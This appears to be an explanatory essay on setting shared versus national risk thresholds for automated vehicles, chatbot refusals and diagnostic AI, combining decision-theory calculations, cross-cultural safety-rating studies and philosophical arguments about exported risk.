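The first two rows correspond to the two readings of "national specificities". The country with 18 deaths gets a limit of 4 if the phrase refers to local standards of driving, and 2 if it refers to local conditions. The third rule sets a uniform death rate, so the machine must make up for missing barriers and slow ambulances as well as bad drivers.

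The multiple of 4.5 comes from surveys and isn't in the UN rules, which only require a system to match the careful driver. But the multiple doesn't affect the ratio between the two countries' limits, which is six with local drivers and three with a common driver on local roads.

### Is the flexible wording a strength?

The best practical argument for leaving out a number is that countries with very different systems supported the result. A representative of the carmakers' association OICA told the Forum in March that the texts bridged the two treaties and different ways of certifying vehicles. To agree on a number, negotiators would have had to choose between limits as far apart as 0.7 and 4, and a country that found the figure unacceptable could have stayed out.

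One number would also suit some vehicles badly, because the rules cover both slow campus shuttles and motorway trucks, and an hour of operation exposes people to very different dangers in each. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomes the rules' neutrality on technology and uses. He expects them to help prevent the fragmented national approaches that have caused extra work for developers. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party that drafted the rules, told AFP that the rules were "not a compromise on safety".

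Common procedures may help even where countries want different limits. If every manufacturer describes its operating conditions and reports crashes in the same way, a cautious government can see how a car has performed elsewhere and decide whether that is safe enough. Governments often cannot make such comparisons now.

The objection is that the disagreement will still come up in each approval. The manufacturer proposes what counts as a careful driver, and an authority accepts or rejects the proposal. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions, both in line with the rules. Outsiders might find it hard to see why, since a fixed limit is public while the details of a safety case may be commercially sensitive.

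Mutual recognition makes this more serious under Regulation No. 185. Once one authority approves a car, the other countries applying the regulation should accept it. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked in January whether a provision on the competence of authorities also applied to those receiving an approval, and Britain replied that it applied only to those granting one. A country with a cautious public may therefore have to accept another country's judgement about a reference driver it would not have chosen itself. A manufacturer could also apply first to the authority it expects to be most sympathetic. European railways recognize one another's approvals too, but they have fixed targets for dangerous failures of electronic parts.

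Countries would keep some control over how the cars operate. The EU's 2022 regulation, for example, lets member states regulate the movement and safe operation of fully automated vehicles in traffic. A strict country could use that freedom to limit speeds or routes, though this is a clumsy way to object to a reference driver.

A numerical threshold wouldn't end these arguments either, because a predicted death rate depends on the simulation behind it. Dutch risk estimates for chemical plants had the same problem until the Netherlands made everyone use the same method. The European Commission's October proposals would standardize some of the process for self-driving vehicles. They would harmonize safety management audits, have countries recognize one another's audit certificates, and define reportable incidents by objective, measurable criteria. These changes wouldn't set a common reference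 driver, but they would make it easier to notice when two authorities had used different ones.

The objection therefore has much more force against Regulation No. 185 than against the global technical regulation, under which each country makes its own decision and manufacturers bear the cost of repeated assessments. It is also somewhat urgent, because a UNECE official told AFP that a few manufacturers were ready to start. A request to extend the drafting group's mandate, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, gives January 2028 as the expected date for the first draft amendments and January 2029 for the final ones. Unless the guidance settles the matter in March, the authorities that grant the first approvals will decide in practice how much care the "careful driver" standard requires.

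## Choosing one setting for an AI model used in many countries

A company that offers a chatbot worldwide has to decide how cautious to make it. A more cautious chatbot will help fewer people do harm, but it will also make more *wrongful refusals*, which are refusals of harmless requests.

Suppose 1,000 people ask which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Of these, 970 want to avoid an accident and 30 want to hurt someone (the figures are invented). If the model can't tell them apart, it must either give 30 harmful answers or wrongly refuse 970 people. A better model might pick up clues about who is asking and why, or give a partial answer with a warning, but some requests will remain ambiguous.

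### The threshold for answering

Let p be the probability that answering a request leads to harm, and suppose that a harmful answer is k times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Answering then has an expected cost of p × k. Refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p, because a refusal is wrongful only if the request was harmless. The model should answer when

p × k < 1 − p, or equivalently p < 1 ÷ (1 + k).

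Three hypothetical countries of equal size have a k of 9 (lenient), 19 (middle) and 99 (strict). They want the model to answer when the probability of harm is below 10%, 5% and 1% respectively. The question about cleaners has a 3% probability of harm. The 30 harmful answers are as bad as 270 wrongful refusals in the lenient country, 570 in the middle one and 2,970 in the strict one. Refusing everybody produces 970 wrongful refusals in each country, so only the strict country wants the model to refuse.

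All three countries agree on any request with a probability of harm below 1% or above 10%, so a developer could find out how much their disagreement matters by counting the requests in between. If a better model can sort most of those requests into clearly safe and clearly dangerous, the choice of threshold will matter less.

Researchers could measure k by asking people how many wrongful refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful answer. The national surveys of trust in AI didn't include this question, so the three values here are invented. The developer may have its own k too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as a goal, alongside usefulness and preventing serious harm. A harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit or a newspaper story, while somebody who gets a wrongful refusal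 usually looks elsewhere. A company could therefore make its model refuse more often than users want in any of the three countries, though competition for customers gives it a reason to refuse less.

### How people in different countries rate the same outputs

Developers often pay people to rate whether a text or image is safe, and use the ratings to train and test models. Three older datasets let researchers study how these ratings differ between countries, though each has limits.

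Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings from people in the United States and India of 990 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. The paper's analysis concentrates on a second set of 350 conversations, rated only by Americans, so it doesn't compare the two countries.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English-language social media comments. The dataset has about 4,500 comments, each rated by at least three people from each of eight world regions. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. However, the researchers chose half of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so the dataset contains more disagreement than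 ordinary text would.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people who rated chatbots' replies in their own conversations. If Mexicans gave lower safety ratings than Britons, they might be stricter or might have asked about riskier subjects.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed these three datasets and five others. They grouped countries into "cultural zones" using a long-running international survey of values. Their statistical model first allowed for some people being stricter than others and some items being more harmful than others. They then added each person's cultural zone to the model and measured how much of the variation in strictness between people the zones explained.

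| Dataset | What people rated | Variation between raters explained by cultural zone | Items unsafe to one cultural group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Chatbot conversations | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| D3CODE | Social-media comments | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1.4% | Not calculated |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 2.6% | 13.9% |

Across all eight datasets, cultural zone explained an average of about 5% of the variation between raters. Age, gender and ethnicity together explained about as much. Nationality might explain somewhat more than zone, because each zone combines different countries. The 5% is a share of the differences in raters' overall strictness, and excludes disagreement that comes from how individuals react to particular items. Similarly, differences between countries made up roughly 8% of the variance in willingness to delegate to AI.

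Two countries can be equally strict on average but disagree about particular subjects, for example if one is stricter about religion and the other about violence. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also divided raters into four broad groups according to their countries' values, and looked for items that only one group would probably consider unsafe. One was a comment scolding the Catholic Church. All five raters from the more traditional of two groups called it offensive, while none of the eight from the more secular group did.

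In most of the datasets, only one group judged about 10% of items to be unsafe while the other did not. In DICES, where the groups correspond to the two countries, 107 conversations were unsafe only to the Indian raters and 23 only to the Americans. These figures are rough, because the method accepts as few as three ratings from a group. Saakyan and colleagues found that the overall share falls to about 3% with a stricter statistical cutoff. The share is probably lower among everyday requests, since researchers chose much of this material to be provocative.

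People also seem to disagree most about the prompts for which a developer most needs guidance. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts and disagreed more about those with intermediate to high levels of harm. The study doesn't compare countries.

Results from Saakyan and colleagues suggest that an AI model can't yet replace the missing raters. They had four language models predict each cultural group's verdict. On the D3CODE comments, none consistently did better than a program that always answers "unsafe". All four were fairly small, and stronger models may do better.

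None of these ratings measures k separately from p. Someone may call a reply unsafe because they think it is likely to cause harm, which is a view about p, or because they think the harm would be serious, which is a view about k. The datasets show that countries would draw the line between safe and unsafe replies in somewhat different places, but they don't explain why.

### Four rules for one setting

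Suppose a developer knows that the three countries have k values of 9, 19 and 99, and must choose one threshold for all of them. It could minimize their average cost. The average k is

(9 + 19 + 99) ÷ 3 ≈ 42.3,

which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 43.3, or about 2.3%. This is well below 5.3%, the average of the three preferred thresholds, because the strict country counts each harmful answer so heavily.

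The developer could instead use the threshold of the median country, 5%, or of the strictest, 1%. It could also choose the threshold that minimizes the largest *regret* of any country. A country's regret is how much worse off it is than it would be under its own preferred setting.

Calculating regret requires an assumption about how many requests there are at each level of risk. The simplest is that harm probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a threshold of t, the average cost per request is then

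k × t² ÷ 2 (harmful answers) + (1 − t)² ÷ 2 (wrongful refusals).

Subtracting the cost at the country's preferred threshold leaves

regret = (1 + k) ÷ 2 × (t − preferred threshold)².

Regret grows with the square of the distance, and it grows faster in countries with a high k. Raising t from 1% makes the strict country worse off and the lenient one better off, so the worst regret is smallest where the two are equal:

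5 × (0.10 − t)² = 50 × (t − 0.01)², which gives t ≈ 3.2%.

The table shows each country's regret, in wrongful refusals (or harm equally bad) per 1,000 requests.

| Rule | Threshold | Lenient country | Middle country | Strict country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 2.3% | 29.6 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Median country | 5% | 12.5 | 0 | 80 |
| Strictest country | 1% | 40.5 | 16 | 0 |
| Smallest worst regret | 3.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 | 23.4 |

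The median rule leaves the strict country with by far the largest regret in the table, because it takes no account of how strongly a country objects. But it is hard to manipulate. If the strict country exaggerated and reported a k of 999, the lowest-average-cost threshold would fall from 2.3% to 0.3% and the smallest-worst-regret threshold from 3.2% to 1%, while the median would stay at 5%. The strictest-country rule is the easiest to manipulate, since any government can lower the threshold for everyone by naming a higher k. (Whether a strict country may bind others in this way is an ethical question.)

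Assuming an even spread of risk is unrealistic, because most requests to a chatbot are harmless. However, only the spread between 1% and 10% affects these comparisons, since the countries agree about requests outside that range. If requests become rarer as risk rises, with a quarter as many each time the probability of harm doubles, the threshold that minimizes the worst regret drops from 3.2% to about 2.1%. The other three thresholds stay the same, though the regrets in the table change.

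All these comparisons assume that a wrongful refusal is equally harmful everywhere, which may be false. A refusal to discuss a child's fever does more damage where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away than where a parent can ring a nurse. The ratio k doesn't measure this difference between countries, because it only compares two harms within one country.

Suppose instead that a *harmful answer* is equally bad in all three countries. A wrongful refusal is then a ninth as bad as a harmful answer in the lenient country, a nineteenth in the middle one and a ninety-ninth in the strict one. The combined k becomes

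3 ÷ (1/9 + 1/19 + 1/99) ≈ 17.3,

and the threshold with the lowest average cost rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. The threshold with the smallest worst regret rises to 5.6%. Nobody in any of the countries has changed their mind about how cautious the model should be. The developer has only changed the unit in which it compares them, and now answers requests more than twice as risky.

### When countries also disagree about the danger

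So far, the three countries have agreed on p, the probability that a request causes harm, but in practice they may disagree about that too. A developer would then have to combine both their beliefs about p and their values, expressed by k. An obvious approach is to average the beliefs and the values separately and put the two averages into the formula.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that no method of this kind can satisfy four reasonable-sounding conditions without letting one member's beliefs decide:

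- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
- If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an option when there is another that every member prefers.

An example with two countries shows how averaging breaks the last condition.

| | Probability of harm | k | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
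| Country A | 8% | 9 | 10% | Answer |
| Country B | 0.5% | 99 | 1% | Answer |
| Average of the two | 4.25% | 54 | 1.8% | Refuse |

The developer has the model refuse a request that both countries want it to answer. A different formula might get this case right, but Hylland and Zeckhauser's result means it would fail in some other case or always follow one country's beliefs.

The theorem therefore means that a developer can't promise both to combine every country's view of the risks with every country's values and never to overrule all the countries at once. It doesn't rule out a single threshold or affect the comparison of the four rules, where all the countries accepted the same probabilities. A developer can also use one set of probabilities by applying its own risk estimate to every country, but it then overrides the countries that disagree with the estimate, possibly all of them.

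Bringing the countries' beliefs close together may not be enough. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who find a range of probabilities plausible, but some probabilities more plausible than others. A planner who wants to respect every unanimous preference must ignore somebody, even if people's beliefs differ only slightly, unless at least one probability estimate is among everyone's most plausible.

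The main reply is that unanimous preferences don't always deserve respect. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so fighting is worthwhile for him only if he is more than 83% sure of winning. Both are at least 85% sure. They both prefer to fight only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group should have to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the probabilities. The group can then use a weighted sum of its members' beliefs and a weighted sum of their values without contradiction.

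This reply works well for the chatbot, because Country B wants the model to answer only because it thinks the request is almost harmless. If both countries came to accept a probability of 4.25%, Country B would want a refusal and the agreement would disappear. But the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues doesn't determine how much weight each member should have. A chatbot's developer still has to decide that, including how much a wrongful refusal in one country counts relative to one in another.

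There is also more than one way to average beliefs. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) further requires the group to revise its beliefs consistently as evidence arrives. Under some other mild conditions, the group must then combine values by an ordinary weighted average but beliefs by a geometric one, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For Countries A and B, with equal weights, the geometric average gives a probability of harm of about 2.0% instead of 4.25%. That is still just high enough for the model to refuse.

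Disagreements about p and k call for different responses. Evidence can narrow a disagreement about p. If a developer finds that people who ask about cleaners hardly ever misuse the answer, both countries have a reason to revise their estimates. Such evidence can't settle a disagreement about k, which is about how bad a poisoning is compared with 50 unanswered questions. A developer that collected only safe-or-unsafe ratings couldn't tell whether the countries disagreed about p or k.

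### Common limits, local versions and user settings

Developers can apply more than one threshold. OpenAI's published rules, for example, set fixed limits for all countries but leave some room for local versions and individual instructions.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out what may vary between countries. Wherever the company's models run, they must not enable severe harms such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance, and nobody may use them for targeted exclusion or manipulation. In OpenAI's consumer products, such as ChatGPT, a local version may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires the model to leave something out, each affected response must state what type of information is missing and why. The company was testing a version for students in Estonia,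 with the local curriculum and teaching methods.

The limits on severe harm work like a very high k for every country. If one harmful answer is as bad as a million wrongful refusals, the model should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above about one in a million. A single worldwide limit is easiest to defend for severe harms, partly because the victims of a terrorist attack may live in a different country from the person who asked the model for help.

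The rules give less guidance on ordinary requests, such as those about medicines, sex or insults. They let national law limit what the model tells people, but they don't specify whether the model should refuse more often in countries where the public is more cautious and no law requires refusals. They also don't set a numerical threshold for any country.

In *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, Abdullahi describes talks about a version for the United Arab Emirates as part of a shift towards AI products shaped by local laws, culture and politics. Under the February rules, ChatGPT would have to tell Emirati users when it left out information to comply with the law. If a government refused to allow these notices, OpenAI would have to drop either the disclosure rule or the local version.

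OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers who build applications on the model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits set by both. Under this ordering, which OpenAI calls the "chain of command", a Japanese hospital could make its own application more cautious than the model's default without OpenAI having to choose a setting for Japan.

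The revision also added a default of following relevant social norms, and guidance on using conversations and memories to work out what people want. This could let a model adapt to local expectations without a separate setting for each country, but the model must judge which norms are relevant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the change is probably modest.

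Some local adjustment would be necessary even if every country had the same k, because the same request can be more dangerous in one place than another. Instructions for evading one country's identity checks are useful to criminals there but nearly useless elsewhere. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for different countries, scores how much each test request depends on a country's own laws, systems or circumstances. A score of 1 means the request applies equally anywhere, and a 5 means it has no equivalent in other countries. A developer that tests only with generic requests may underestimate p for country-specific ones.

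Settings that users choose would accommodate differences within countries, which are larger than those between them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from the PRISM survey, whose participants came from 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. Some people wanted safety guardrails and others rejected them. People also often distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do when asked, which a single national threshold can't reflect.

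User settings work best when the user bears the risk. A climber can reasonably ask for frank advice about a dangerous route, and a person who dislikes graphic descriptions can ask for fewer of them. But someone who wants to poison a neighbour would also choose the most permissive setting, so somebody other than the user has to set the threshold for requests that endanger other people.

### Travellers, wrong locations and minorities

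A local setting only helps if the developer knows which one to apply. The developer may infer a user's country from their IP address, but this gives the wrong country when the user connects through a VPN server abroad.

Mistakes in the two directions are not equally serious. Suppose a developer gives the lenient country its preferred threshold of 10% and the strict one its preferred 1%, and harm probabilities are again spread evenly. A user from the lenient country who gets the strict setting by mistake has a regret of 40.5 per 1,000 requests. A user from the strict country who gets the lenient setting has a regret of

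50 × (0.10 − 0.01)² × 1,000 = 405.

A shared threshold of 3.2% would give each strict-country user a loss of 23.4. Separate settings are therefore better for these users only if the developer gives fewer than about 6% of them the lenient setting. Lenient-country users benefit from separate settings even if the developer gives half of them the strict setting.

When the location is uncertain, the developer can average the k values by how likely each country is. If a user is 80% likely to be in the lenient country and 20% likely to be in the strict one, then

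k = 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 99 = 27,

and the threshold is 1 ÷ 28, or about 3.6%. A fairly small chance that the user is in the strict country brings the threshold most of the way down from 10%.

Travellers are a harder case, because their location doesn't settle which country's setting they should get. A woman from the strict country who spends a week in the lenient one needs the local emergency number and has to obey local law, but she keeps her own values. The same is true of many migrants. When Saakyan and colleagues assigned raters to cultural zones, they preferred country of birth or longest residence to current residence, because recent immigrants may not have adopted the values of their new country. They also preferred country of birth to nationality, because raters with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them more on a paid platform.

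A chatbot seldom has such information. If it did use it, two people in the same city could ask the same question and one would be refused an answer because of where she was born. It is reasonable to use location to decide which laws and local facts apply, but location is a poor guide to how much risk a particular person accepts.

Minorities can lose out even when the developer identifies everyone's location correctly. Suppose 90% of a country's people have a k of 9 and a minority of 10% has a k of 99, perhaps because harmful answers about their religion lead to attacks on them. If the developer uses the median citizen's k, the threshold is 10% and the minority's regret is 405 per 1,000 requests. Minimizing average regret instead means using the mean k of 18, which lowers the threshold to 5.3%. The minority's regret then falls to 91, and the majority's rises from zero to 11.

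Sometimes the local majority is less concerned about harm to a minority than people elsewhere are. Saakyan and colleagues analysed datasets that included a post congratulating Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from countries with secular values and an emphasis on self-expression called it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries that put more emphasis on economic and physical security. A model that followed the second group would let through more hostility towards gay people, including those living in that group's own countries.

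OpenAI's worldwide limit on persecution should prevent the worst cases, but it might not cover a single insulting post. Davani and colleagues warn that moderation rules shouldn't necessarily differ for a group just because it finds more content offensive than another group does. Before relaxing a setting for a country, a developer could at least check the ratings from the people the content targets, not only the national average.

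## Ethical arguments for uniform and local thresholds

Using a formula to combine what several countries want from a machine doesn't establish that a company ought to give each country what it wants. Ethicists were arguing about exported risk long before self-driving cars, mostly over asbestos, pesticides and chemical waste. Their arguments bear on four positions: one minimum safety standard everywhere, limits chosen freely by each country, the strictest country's limit everywhere, and a common minimum that countries may tighten.

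In a hypothetical example, a diagnostic AI reads chest X-rays in a rich country and a poor one, and misses 10 of every 100 cases of serious lung disease. Specialists in the rich country miss 5. In the poor country, one overworked general doctor reads the X-rays for a whole district and misses 30. The AI and the doctors raise false alarms equally often.

| Rule | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
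| At most 5 misses per 100 everywhere | AI forbidden | AI forbidden |
| At most 10 misses per 100 everywhere | AI allowed | AI allowed |
| No more misses than local doctors | AI forbidden | AI allowed |

No single absolute threshold can both keep the AI from replacing better doctors in the rich country and let it replace worse care in the poor one. The relative threshold does both, but it would also let a company sell the poor country a program that misses 29.

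### Equal protection for every life

The argument for one minimum everywhere is that people deserve the same protection wherever they live. Shrader-Frechette (1991) made this argument in *Risk and Rationality* against American companies that moved dangerous work abroad. Amatex, a Pennsylvania firm, closed its asbestos plants in the United States and opened others just across the Mexican border. No rules there protected workers from asbestos, nobody monitored the dust, and children walked to school along a road covered in asbestos waste. Such moves reflect what Shrader-Frechette calls the "isolationist strategy", the view that a company need only meet the conditions set by the country that receives the risk. Those conditions are often minimal.

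Shrader-Frechette holds that equal treatment needs no defence, so anyone who wants to expose some people to more risk than others has to justify it. One possible justification is that the unequal risk brings social progress. Building the American transcontinental railroad killed up to 3 in every 1,000 workers a year, but it helped make the country rich. Shrader-Frechette replies that this reasoning allows a majority to sacrifice any minority, and that unequal risk is acceptable only if it also benefits those who bear it.

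Defenders of exported risk also say that a dangerous job is better than no job. Her moral reply draws on John Stuart Mill, who called security "the most vital of all interests". She argues that if a large enough benefit could always justify taking it away, even sadism would be permissible when the sadist enjoyed it enough. She also disputes the benefits. A pesticide executive defended selling a product that was banned in the United States as "helping the hungry world eat", but poor countries used 50–70% of their pesticides on crops for export.

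She also does not accept that the workers consented. People can consent only if they know how likely and how serious the harm is and have a real alternative, and those who take the most dangerous jobs usually have the fewest alternatives.

Shrader-Frechette gives more weight to the defence that a company that adopts safer methods on its own may lose to competitors that don't. She concludes that governments and citizens have much of the duty to prevent the harm, through regulation, export controls and boycotts. This risk to individual companies is a good practical reason for a common standard, because a common standard binds all the competitors at once.

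Her argument applies most directly to a company that sells poor countries an old model after withdrawing it at home as unsafe. Like the asbestos firms, that company has a safer method and saves money by not using it. The X-ray program is different because it lowers the risk for the patients who depend on it. The unequal limit would be acceptable by her standard, and she grants that equal treatment doesn't always mean the same treatment. Equal protection therefore doesn't require the same error rate in both countries.

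It may still require equal checking. Shrader-Frechette, following the philosopher Henry Shue, counts it as an extra wrong when a technology does damage that poor people can't detect because they lack medical advice. If the district has no specialist, a patient whose disease the program misses may never find out. The poor country therefore has a greater need than the rich one for a rule that someone must re-read a sample of the images.

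### Local choice and the benefits of a risk

Local choice has its best philosophical support in work on when one person may put another at risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to have others expose us to danger, and asks when something else overrides it. He reaches his answer by repairing a series of rules:

1. Expose nobody to a risk unless a greater benefit outweighs it. This lets one person suffer for another's gain.
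2. Expose nobody unless the greater benefit is their own. This would stop all car traffic, since a stranger's driving endangers me and usually does nothing for me.
3. Also allow a risk that several people share, if each gains from the arrangement. I may then drive because you may. But this doesn't cover people who trade different risks, such as the neighbours of two factories who each use what the other factory makes.
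4. Allow a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This would permit a society where one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
5. Allow a risk only if that system is also equitable.

Hansson calls the fifth rule a preliminary proposal, and "equitable" can be interpreted in many ways. But the rule suggests why a threshold might differ between countries. The systems through which people exchange risks and benefits, such as hospitals, roads, courts and compensation schemes, are largely national. Introducing robotaxis could be fair in a country where injured cyclists get treatment and damages within months, but unfair in one where they get neither.

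The value of a machine also depends on what it replaces. A rule that ignored local care would treat the X-ray program the same in the poor country, where it improves care, as in the rich one, where it worsens it.

Self-government is a further reason for local thresholds. The people who will live with a machine have a claim to decide on it, and outsiders who overrule them for their own good show them little respect. But local choice is also most open to objection here, because the people who decide may not be the people at risk. Shrader-Frechette describes a Colorado company that offered the president of Sierra Leone up to $25 million to accept millions of tons of toxic waste. The president's signature would have made the deal look like local choice, whatever the people near the dump wanted. Governments that compete for foreign investment also have a reason to set looser limits than their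 citizens would.

She nevertheless opposes giving companies the main responsibility for safety. Governments owe their citizens protection in a way that companies don't, and a government without that responsibility would have no mandate to correct a company that behaved badly.

### The strictest country's limit

If a company applied the strictest country's limit everywhere, nobody would have to bear a risk from the machine that their own society rejects. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives an argument that could support this policy. She treats a machine as a "moral proxy" acting for some person or group. If it acts for its user, and the designer doesn't know how cautious that user is, one attractive principle is to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A developer who doesn't know how cautious each country is could reason the same way.

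Thoma also shows that this caution can mean saving fewer people. In one example, a machine that directs a rescue team must choose between two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the first, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer might have to settle 100 such choices at once. Always choosing the second accident would then save 150 people on average, compared with 100 for always choosing the first, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 would be less than 0.5%.

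In her second case, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Someone who dreads the worse accident may prefer to stay. Over 100,000 such choices, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

She concludes that a machine acting for its user may be cautious, while one acting for designers or regulators should simply minimize expected harm. The first approach almost certainly leads to more deaths overall, and the second imposes choices that many users would reject, in matters people used to decide for themselves. An international standard covers a very large number of cases, so her argument counts against letting a committee adopt the most cautious country's attitude for everyone.

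The appeal to caution fails for the X-ray program because, however cautious a patient in the poor country is, a 10% chance of a missed disease is better than a 30% chance. A worldwide limit of 5 misses, adopted to satisfy the rich country, would spare patients in the poor country a machine risk that another society rejects. But without the program, 200 more of every 1,000 sick people there would go undiagnosed.

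The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that such rules must, at a minimum, save more people than they kill. Part of the reasoning was that expensive rules make people poorer and therefore less healthy, according to *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic account from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation. The link between expensive rules and worse health is hard to measure, but the harm is much more direct when a rule keeps out a machine that is better than the care people now get.

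The best-known estimate of such harm concerns self-driving cars. In 2017 Kalra and Groves, at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, modelled road deaths in the United States under three rules for allowing these cars on the road. One rule allowed them once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others required them to be 75% or 90% safer. The 10% rule saved more lives in nearly every scenario, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

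The reasoning is easy to reproduce on a small scale. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, a machine that is 10% safer could take over all the driving now, and one that is 75% safer will be ready in ten years. Early admission saves 100 people a year, or 1,000 over the decade. But if a notorious early crash delayed the better machine by two years, the country would save 100 people instead of 750 in each of those years, and the delay would cost

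2 × (750 − 100) = 1,300 lives.

Early admission would then be the worse policy. Such a delay is plausible, since Cruise never recovered from one badly handled collision.

In later criticism, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving safety, argued that reducing total deaths isn't enough if the cars shift risk onto pedestrians or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. The model is now partly of historical interest, because Waymo's reported safety record already well exceeds the 10% improvement at which the early policy would have allowed the cars on the road. Its lesson about the harm of waiting still applies wherever people perform poorly and a better machine already exists.

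### A common minimum and Donaldson's test

A common minimum with stricter local rules would forbid some things everywhere and leave the rest to each country. The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson has defended this kind of approach since the 1980s. In *Moral Minimums for Multinationals* (1989), he proposed international standards to protect, among other things, free speech, property and a minimum of education and subsistence. In *Values in Tension* (1996), he argued for a position between following every local custom and applying home standards everywhere.

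*Multinational decision-making*, a 1985 paper, contains his test for managers, which he calls an "ethical algorithm". It applies when the host country permits something that the company's home country doesn't:

1. The manager asks whether the host country permits the practice because of its level of economic development or for some other reason, such as its culture.
2. If the reason is economic, the company may go ahead only if people in the home country would accept the practice at a similar level of development.
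3. If the reason isn't economic, the company may go ahead only if it can't do business successfully there without the practice, and the practice doesn't clearly violate a fundamental international right.

A company from the rich country may want to sell its X-ray program in the poor one. The poor country permits the program for an economic reason, since it can't afford enough specialists. Most people in the rich country would surely accept a program that misses 10 diseases in 100 if their own doctors missed 30, so the sale passes this test.

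It would fail if the company could cut the misses to 6 by retraining the program on local images at a small cost, and hadn't bothered. People in the rich country wouldn't accept that neglect even if they were poorer. The permission also expires once the poor country trains more doctors and their misses fall to 8, because the program is then worse than the available care there too. The comparison may also come out differently inside the rich country, for example at a remote clinic where patients wait four months for a specialist. In that case, it should be made by clinic rather than by country.

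Now suppose doctors in the host country customarily don't tell patients how they reached a diagnosis, and the company wants to conceal the program's role. Disclosure costs almost nothing, so poverty doesn't explain the custom. The company could inform patients and still do business there, so Donaldson's test requires it to inform them, which makes the test stricter in this case than local choice.

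The test is hard to apply when the practice is tolerating a higher rate of error. Say a host country accepts twice as many robotaxi crashes as the home country does. If the reason is that its human drivers are dangerous and it can't yet afford better roads, people at home might accept the same rate in those conditions, and the company could sell its existing cars. If the reason is cultural, the company would have to use safer cars, because it could operate with them. The manager therefore needs to know why tolerance differs, but surveys across countries have failed to establish this.

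Economic and cultural differences may not be so separate. Stark (2015), in *Inverting Donaldson's Framework*, asks what would change if we treated economic conflicts as the result of two economies acting on each other, instead of two stages of development. If the rich country's hospitals recruit the poor country's radiologists, for example, they help create the shortage that makes the X-ray program look good. The program may still be the best thing for patients this year, but the rich country would owe them more than permission to buy it. Shrader-Frechette similarly argues that people who enjoy cheap goods made under dangerous conditions owe something to those who bore the danger.

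For medicine, a minimum standard based on the care patients would otherwise get makes more sense than an absolute limit on misses. A limit of 5 misses would keep out the program, while a limit of 30 would be too loose to matter in the rich country. Every country would instead require that a machine be no worse than the care otherwise available, that someone test it on local patients, and that patients know about it. Countries could then add stricter limits. This approach accepts two levels of care for now, and a cheap program could become an excuse for never training the doctors. Regularly comparing the program with the available care would help, but only if someone has the power to withdraw it.

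### Whether stricter demands on machines are a bias

All four positions assume that a society's tolerance of machine error deserves some respect. That tolerance may deserve little if people demand more of machines than of humans only out of prejudice. In the forecasting experiments on algorithm aversion, many people bet on a human who was less accurate than the model. They weren't in danger and had nobody to hold responsible, so it is hard to see what they gained, and their choice looks like a bias.

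Deployed machines differ from people in several ways, and the most important is that their failures can be correlated. Cars that share software can all make the same error on the same day, which human drivers rarely do.

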